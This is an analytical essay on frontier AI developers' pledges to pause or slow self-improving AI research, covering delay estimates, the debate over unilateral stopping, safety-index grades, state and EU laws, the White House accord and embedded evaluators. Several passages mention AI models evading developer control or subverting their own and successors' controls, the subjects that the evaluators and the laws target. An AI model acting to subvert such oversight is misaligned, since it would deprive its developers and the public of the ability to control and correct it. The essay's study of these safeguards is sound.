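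Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much the 14-day wait would delay AI milestones if it were kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. The median delay was about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

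*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) looks at a later milestone, artificial superintelligence. It finds that a 14-day wait would delay that milestone by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. These results fit with Lifland's, but they are not independent confirmation because they come from the same simulation. In the simple example, a total delay of 37 days would take about 26 waits if each new model were only slightly better, or about five if each doubled the speed of research.

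Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock argue that his proposals would not gain that much time. Their figures clearly support this, since a gain of 126 days is about a third of a year, and the wait that Anthropic has adopted would gain much less.

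The pretraining delay may achieve even less, even though it looks larger. Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but he thinks the simulation slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Anthropic's policy puts the usual gain in algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year. At that rate, six more weeks would make algorithms about 14% more efficient, so the model would start training later but with better methods. Anthropic could also use the computing power for other work in the meantime, as OpenAI largely did when it restricted Astra in August.

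Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A six-week delay could erase much of a company's commercial lead and still do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

### Too short, too long, or a useful start

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless. He supposed that once self-improvement took off, Anthropic would need six more generations of Claude to reach AI that it could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that AI by 84 days.

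Häggström deliberately made this estimate generous to Anthropic by assuming that no progress happens during the waits. If the previous model keeps helping and each new model is only slightly better, as in the first column of the table, six 14-day waits would gain about eight days. By Häggström's method, six 60-day waits would gain almost a year, nearly three times what Gould and Bostock found for waits of that length. The more realistic estimates therefore strengthen his complaint that 14 days is too short. He would prefer the company to stop altogether, whatever its rivals do, a position that is part of a wider dispute.

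Lifland was more favourable. He called the effect of the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thought Anthropic would benefit from practising the technique. He supported a longer, legally required wait, but preferred to pace development by capping the computing power used for AI research. Practice may be the best argument for so short a wait. If Anthropic learns now how to separate safety work from capabilities research, and how evaluators can confirm the separation, a longer wait would be easier to introduce later.

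Others object to delaying AI at all. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on LessWrong on the day of the announcement, argues that a pause would probably end the investment boom that drives AI progress, and that the boom would be difficult to restart. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This argument is about pauses in general and is much weaker against a measure as small as Anthropic's. The company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because rumours had spread that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

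Many ordinary users were hostile. InfoQ quoted one who hoped Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI, and another who suspected the two companies of using public alarm to win government protection from competitors.

### OpenAI answers the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

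They proposed two principles for the whole industry, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Amodei had already credited OpenAI in his essay for this measure, Parekh notes, and, according to InfoQ, for starting that summer to assess the risks of internal training and deployment.

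Downes considered the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company that could not meet it. But neither principle gives a number, and a limit that evolves can rise whenever a company is ready to pass it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is at least specific enough for someone with inside access to tell whether the company has kept its pledge.

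Musk and Hassabis had both endorsed the September essay, but neither appears to have responded publicly to the sequel by December 2. Google and SpaceX's AI division had not announced waiting periods by then either.

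## Whether a developer should stop alone or continue with stronger safeguards

Others shared Häggström's view that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals did. By autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander thought this view had become the consensus among people worried about AI, and he argued against it in a post called *Against SURA* (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). The post started a debate that ran through November and into December. Alexander and many of his critics would welcome a worldwide pause, but they disagree about what a careful company should do without one.

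### What Alexander argued against

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which has three parts:

- A company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it.
- Employees who take alignment seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.
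- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries carry on.

Alexander adds that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". His criticism is therefore narrower than it first appears, because a company that stopped for two months and then reconsidered would not fit the definition of SURA.

Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) compares SURA with two other plans. Plan A is a global pause, and Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on one. Under Plan C, the careful companies first build the largest lead they can. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together and use the time their lead gives them to make one system safe. They release that system just before less careful companies catch up.

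In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander considers Plan A better but unlikely, so a large share of good futures depends on Plan C. Plan C needs companies that care about alignment to lead the race, and SURA would take them out of it. Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four premises: that alignment is very likely to fail under Plan C, that racing is wrong regardless of its consequences, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause.

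Mowshowitz agrees that the low odds of a global pause are Alexander's best point. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, and he doesn't think refuting all four premises would settle the matter.

### The case for continuing

Most arguments for continuing start from the value of being ahead of competitors. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring training more closely, or by delaying when something looks risky. Both are expensive, and only a company that is ahead is able to do them. If the leaders stopped now, the post argues, the companies behind would catch up, and competition would push all of them towards riskier strategies. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

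A company that stops may also lose influence over policy. CA23 (2026) mostly criticizes Anthropic in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, but accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. How much this influence achieves is less clear. Leaders of four major developers backed pacing in September, but Trump rejected the idea within days.

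Stopping could also hurt safety research, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, and a company that no longer trains them cannot study it. The loss would be small at first, since the company would still have its existing models, but it would grow as rivals moved ahead. This argument is therefore much stronger against stopping permanently than against stopping for a few months.

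In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) applies similar reasoning to staff. He argues that if someone turns down an alignment job at a leading company, an equally good engineer who doesn't care about extinction will take it. Someone inside the company also has more influence, partly because they can threaten to resign publicly. The comparison with companies is imperfect because an employer can fill a vacancy quickly, whereas a rival needs time to build what the leader would have built. Gaining that time is one purpose of a stop.

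Decker also thinks it is too early to stop, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, which now looks silly. He rules out a sudden takeoff because each new model has needed exponentially more computing power. That is a good reason to doubt a takeoff lasting hours, but the companies' pledges concern slower changes, such as a doubling in the pace of progress. Eight days after Decker's post, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold.

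### The case for stopping

Continuing under stronger safeguards is safe only if the safeguards work, and no company has shown that it can control AI that improves itself. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

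The most developed proposal for continuing with safeguards relies on safety cases. A company would halt if outside auditors found its case unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while under pressure to let work continue, and companies might end up doing the same dangerous things with the auditors' approval.

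Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. This is a particular risk with automated research, which may keep accelerating while a company's auditors read the safety case. A thief could also steal the company's research methods before it had built any model that needed a safety case.

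Decker agrees that nobody will ever be certain of having solved alignment, but concludes that a pause that required certainty would never end. The same uncertainty is a problem for his own position, because a company that can't tell when its models are safe will also struggle to tell when to stop.

Another argument is that a stop would make a company's warnings more believable than if it kept selling AI, because few companies would give up their lead for a danger they had invented. Lifland wants a pause partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiations. Coxon's resignation shows on a small scale how a personal sacrifice can attract attention. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that when the TV interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei that month whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei brought up Coxon. Such attention does not amount to a change in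 policy, and no frontier developer has tested what a full stop would do.

### Whether the duty depends on rivals

Some people hold that a company must not build something that might kill everyone, whatever its rivals would do, just as a person must not commit a murder that someone else would otherwise commit. Mowshowitz does not base his ethics on such rules, but still thinks anyone helping to build such a thing needs a very good reason to continue. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, is unsure whether being safer than the competition is a good enough reason. He is confident that a company that relies on this reason takes on an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that force the choice.

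Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers Plan C the opposite of what Alexander used to recommend. Alexander once distinguished between asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones, which work equally well for anybody. Logical debate is asymmetric because, done properly, it can prove only true things, while violence is symmetric. Buterin equates Plan C with openly nationalist calls for America to win the race because, in his view, both involve people who believe they are the good side accelerating to get there before the bad side.

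This objection weakens one of the premises of Plan C. Every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one, so a company's confidence that it is safer than its rivals is poor evidence that it is. Some developers may still be more careful than others. CA23, for example, describes Anthropic's current models as obviously better aligned than OpenAI's. But a company that continues because it believes it is safer should want outsiders to make the comparison.

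Alexander replied that he wants a mutual pause first and, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that the second might not happen. He rejects the idea that the better side should "unilaterally surrender" if bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander thinks war is evil, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but would not ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

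In one of Pace's comparisons, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The analogies differ mainly in whether the well-meaning group is itself a danger. Ukraine's army protects Ukraine, while a second militia is a threat even if its members mean well. Alexander's comparisons therefore suit someone who thinks a careful company could probably control what it builds, and Pace's suit someone who thinks it could not. Pace's Mexican example also makes the problem easier, because the government has already beaten the cartels and can arrest the others, whereas a company that stops has no such power over its rivals. Pace's last example is closer to the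 real choice. In it, an employee works for a safety company that has decided to build a doomsday device on the grounds that its people are more upstanding than the competition's.

### The facts that would change the answer

**The size of the lead** affects the case for both options. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month to spend on safety at the critical point. If that is right, a company that stopped alone would soon fall behind, but Plan C would also achieve very little, because the careful company would have only those few weeks to make its AI safe. A short lead is therefore not in itself a reason to continue.

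**Whether others would follow** is largely a guess. Nobody took up the conditional offer Anthropic made in June, and neither Google nor SpaceX had copied its 14-day wait by early December. But the offer and the wait required little of Anthropic, so the lack of response is weak evidence of how rivals or governments would react if a leading developer stopped altogether.

A careful company's safety advantage over its competitors depends on how well its safeguards work. If they would fail on self-improving AI, it makes little difference which company builds such AI first.

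**What people would do with the time** also matters. Amodei thinks another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. AI may do much of the alignment research itself, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) points out that the amount of time the AI had would still matter.

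An example with invented figures shows how stopping alone can be riskier than continuing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company continues and builds self-improving AI first, 30% if a less careful rival does, and 5% if everyone pauses and uses the time well. Suppose also that if the careful company stops permanently, there is a 10% chance that everyone else stops too. Stopping then carries a risk of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%, compared with 20% for continuing.

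| Assumptions | Risk if it continues | Risk if it stops for good | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 27.5% | Continue |
| The chance that others follow is 50% | 20% | 17.5% | Stop |
| The company's lead and safeguards help little, so its own risk is 28% | 28% | 27.5% | Stop, barely |
| The chance that others follow is 50%, but they use the time badly, so the risk after a pause is 15% | 20% | 22.5% | Continue |

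With the first set of figures, stopping for good is safer only if the chance that others follow is above 40%. If the company's own risk is 28%, that threshold falls to 8%. Two people who agree about almost everything can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one trusts the company's safeguards more.

The comparison favours continuing in one respect, because it assumes that the careful company's work doesn't speed up its rivals. It also ignores the benefits of AI that a stop would delay. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the loss from delay is minuscule compared with the harm of stopping too little, and sees little risk that a society that stopped would not restart for an extremely long time. wolajacy, by contrast, fears that a pause would end the investment boom for good.

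### Stopping for a while, or only in part

Many people in this debate want something between a permanent stop and full speed. Alexander's March dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, made fun of opponents who respond to proposals for a mutual pause by attacking a unilateral one. In November, Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) accused him of making a similar mistake by attacking the weakest kind of unilateral pause.

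In Irving's version, the company pauses first and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Anthropic's June offer was to slow down only once the others had. Going first exposes a company to a limited loss. In the example above, suppose the company resumes with a smaller lead, so that its own risk rises from 20% to 22%. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that others follow is above about 12%, compared with 40% for a permanent stop.

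A company that pauses would have difficulty deciding when to resume. Irving argues that a conditional pause is not always easier for a company to accept than an unconditional one, because the company must act on ambiguous evidence about how others will respond, which companies seldom do. His own plan has the same problem at a later stage. A rival might promise to stop in three months, or stop large training runs but continue its research, and the paused company would have to decide whether that counted as stopping. The company could leave less room for self-serving judgements by publishing its criteria before it paused.

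Irving would also limit the stop to capability work. The company would halt its frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capability research too, and move those staff to alignment and products, so it would still have something to sell. This addresses much of the worry about safety research and some of the worry about money. The company could also define the pause in terms of its existing teams, which is far easier than defining one for a whole industry.

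A pause in automated AI research would have to include small-scale work. Anthropic's six-week training delay probably gained only days because its other research continued. Carlsmith lists several ways restraint can backfire, including political backlash, authoritarian governments gaining ground, and progress that builds up during a halt and then arrives all at once. A company that kept improving its algorithms during a training pause would make such a jump more likely.

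A company that pauses for a fixed period does not have to interpret its rivals' behaviour to decide when to resume, and it can calculate the most it could lose. But a fixed pause suits safety problems poorly, because they may take longer to solve than the pause lasts, and rivals can wait for it to end. It makes most sense when the company has a specific task to finish, such as securing its model weights.

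Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. A government could follow this plan more easily than a company, which can't negotiate with China and must also worry about its American rivals.

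A developer several months ahead of its rivals could still pause first, on its own. A pause of a few weeks would use up part of its lead, but would provide the first real evidence of whether others would follow. If the lead is under a month, as CA23 predicts, the same pause could leave the developer behind, so it would have much better reason to seek an agreement with its closest rivals first.

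## How far outsiders trust the pledges, and what can enforce them

A company that pauses needs rivals to believe the pause is real if it hopes they will follow, and one that continues under safeguards needs people to believe in those safeguards. Outside reviewers have given the companies and their policies mostly poor grades. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that break their own published frameworks, but a developer can still weaken its framework first.

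### Grades for companies and their frameworks

The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and the results for the two areas most relevant to pledges to pause.

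| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. This is clearly true of Anthropic, and Google and Meta also softened their wording. It is harder to justify for OpenAI, which had added its clause about rivals but kept its instruction to halt at the Critical level.

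The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies on automated AI research alone, but some of its comments on individual companies address it. The Institute credits Anthropic with solid tests of its models' ability to do research on their own, and faults xAI for publishing no data on this. It advises OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before deploying it widely within the company.

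The grades are informed opinions more than measurements, because each reviewer chose how to weigh the indicators. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so it is not neutral about pause pledges. The evidence behind the grades ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's slowdown and Anthropic's waiting period.

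A narrower study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored only the text of the twelve published frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. One of the most common gaps was not specifying the capabilities at which a company would pause development. This is compatible with METR's finding that eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting, because METR counted even a vague mention of a pause.

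Neither assessment shows whether companies keep their promises. The best evidence on that concerns older promises, the voluntary commitments on matters such as security and testing that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%.

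The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. This result bears on the later pledges because several frameworks require security as the main safeguard for a model that can automate AI research. The scores may understate companies' security, though, because a company that secured its weights well without describing how would also have scored zero. The 2023 commitments did not include a promise to slow down, so the study cannot show whether a company would keep its word if that meant giving up a lead.

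### Why people doubt the pledges

Most of the doubts concern who makes the decision. The same company tests the model, interprets the results, and loses money if it has to stop. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Even an honest executive may struggle to judge ambiguous evidence fairly under the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

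A company can also change its rules before it has to apply them, and Anthropic's February revision was the best-known case. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

The cost of stopping has also grown. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors who paid that price expect growth, and a long halt would disappoint them. A modest one might not, since the company's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay.

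The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24.

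In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the center made more specific charges alongside the statement. It accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the pledges is right in substance, but "quietly" doesn't fairly describe the February revision, which Anthropic announced and defended at length. It better describes some earlier changes, such as one in March 2025 that Anthropic recorded in a changelog but left out of its website summary.

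The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They cannot all have wanted Anthropic to keep its promise to pause, so their signatures are better evidence that they distrusted the company's image than that they agreed on what it should do. Max Tegmark also signed, although he chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose safety index had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies in July. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because ranking first does not mean a company is safe.

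Amodei had answered many of the same charges in October, when Nathan Calvin of Encode AI published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled some matters better, but defended the new policy, saying the company needed flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to Mythos, and support for a California safety law when AI regulation was politically unpopular.

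The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. But it is little evidence of what the company would do about AI research, because most of the items concern misuse, politics or whom the company sells to. On November 30, twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced its first measures to hold back its own research.

### The case that pledges have raised standards

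Amodei's broader defence is the "race to the top", which he argues works far better if the company setting the example is at the frontier. Some of the evidence supports him. The number of companies with a safety framework of this kind rose from one in September 2023 to twelve by December 2025. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index, whose reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed framework. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI made the same promise within hours and signed agreements with four organisations about two months later.

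Published policies also gave lawmakers something to copy. California now requires large developers to have a framework, and so does the EU's code of practice. METR and Karnofsky had roughly this role in mind for such policies. Amodei writes that Anthropic played a key role in California's law and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

The law now influences the frameworks in turn, so it is hard to say how much the companies' example achieved. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear lines of authority.

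Influence over lawmakers can also work against strict rules. Calvin objected that a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely difficult for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

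The practice of publishing a policy, testing models and reporting the results has spread from company to company and into law, but the promise to stop has not spread in the same way. The company that first made that promise has withdrawn it.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it and takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most capable models, and companies can use the code of practice to show that they have done so. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the act still binds Meta.

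| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The developer must publish one and follow it | Much the same | Signatories must write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it, and the state receives regular risk summaries | Much the same | Covers the development of models headed for the market, but largely not models a company never puts on the market |
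| False statements | Illegal if materially misleading about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Illegal | A company can face a fine for misleading the regulator |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Weakening the framework | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed | Allowed, but the company must still meet the act's duty to reduce systemic risks |

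SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, which would otherwise be voluntary. It also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. This protection may be the law's most useful provision for enforcing pledges about automated AI research, because only people inside a company are likely to see a breach.

The law does not require anyone to set a threshold for automated AI research. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A model that doubled the speed of research while doing as its users asked would not clearly be doing any of these. But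 the framework must explain how the company manages the risk that a model used internally will get around its oversight.

SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from weakening its policy. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic's own former rule was stricter, because it required the company to publish a new version before that version took effect. Anthropic's February revision would have been legal under SB 53 even if the old policy had been the framework the law enforced.

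#### Which document the law enforces

A company can also leave its strongest promises out of the document that the law enforces. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework", which was weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the separate framework as a source of flexibility. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches the risks of internal use, which it can do without committing to much.

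OpenAI also has two documents. It wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet California's law, SB 53, but the instruction to halt development if AI becomes self-improving is in the Preparedness Framework. Suppose OpenAI trained a model that could fully automate its research and kept developing it without the promised safeguards. California's attorney general, the only official who can enforce SB 53, would first have to show that the halt clause was part of the framework OpenAI had to follow. The state would then have to show that the model was Critical, a finding OpenAI makes by its own "holistic judgment". OpenAI could also have amended the clause beforehand.

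If the state won, the fine would be at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised 81,000 times that in its share offering. The publicity would probably hurt a company more than the fine, and a court case could also force it to disclose internal evidence.

A similar dispute over wording arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without its protection against misalignment. OpenAI defended itself with a narrower reading of its own rule. Loose wording leaves more room for such a defence, so the law gives companies some reason to make their promises vaguer.

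SB 53 makes it a separate offence for a developer to make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, even if they concern matters outside its compliance framework. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have kept its 14-day wait, it might be committing this offence, even though the wait is not in its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which would probably protect a mistaken but honest finding that a model was below a threshold.

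#### New York and the EU

New York came closer to legally requiring developers to hold a model back. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying, though not from training, a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Violators would have faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines.

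The EU has the strongest powers. A company that weakened its framework could still be breaking the AI Act if the new version no longer controlled the risks. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to make a company restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

The code of practice mentions self-improvement, but the AI Act mostly exempts research and development done before a company puts a model on the market. A developer that used its best model only internally could therefore avoid much of the law when the danger from automated research was greatest.

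#### Other legal routes

American companies also face more general laws against deception. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its AI research threshold. Now that the company is publicly traded, shareholders can sue if statements of that kind are false or misleading. Regulators can also use consumer protection law, as they have against companies that broke their own privacy policies. These laws punish deception, so they would not stop a company from openly dropping a pledge.

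Public Citizen and other nonprofits are testing whether the courts will go further. In November, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They relied on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings. If they won, a court order would require the companies to stop, regardless of the companies' own frameworks.

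### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29 is a two-page document that creates no new legal requirements. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes:

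1. The company monitors "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
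4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Mascellino, the accord acknowledges that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense, but the companies committed to them regardless. Trump called the accord morally binding.

In most frameworks, the people who decide whether to continue also run the company. The third and fourth layers address this weakness. They would be a considerable improvement at Google, for example, whose framework names no one who can block a deployment. But an auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company itself decides what the controls are meant to do. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which the company must slow down, and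 the first does not mention automated AI research by name.

The accord also gives the government no way to find out whether a company has complied, and sets no penalty if it has not. A company could appoint an auditor, receive a damning report and carry on. The board committee would know about the report, but the four layers do not require the company to publish it.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers often examine a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It points out that such tests miss the risks of internal use, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. A test of the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose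 much earlier.

Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap by working inside the company. They are the only outsiders who could routinely check most pledges about AI research. By early December, evaluators had such arrangements at Anthropic and, in a more limited form, at OpenAI.

| Company | Evaluator | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings |
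| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |
| OpenAI | METR and Goodfire | Part of the same pilot | Under OpenAI's rules on publication and disclosure periods |

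Anthropic announced METR's access on October 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has also given access to SecureBio and Accenture. METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic showed what such access can achieve and how little of the evidence may reach the public.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's four evaluators on November 16 and set out rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and settling disputes. The evaluators are credible organisations, and Apollo's project bears directly on automated AI research. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can reveal this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and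 whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Critics objected that OpenAI's pilot offered less than the employee-like access Altman had promised on September 12. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had done this without being forced to, but noted that the company presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls for only an outside auditor, which is a much easier promise to keep.

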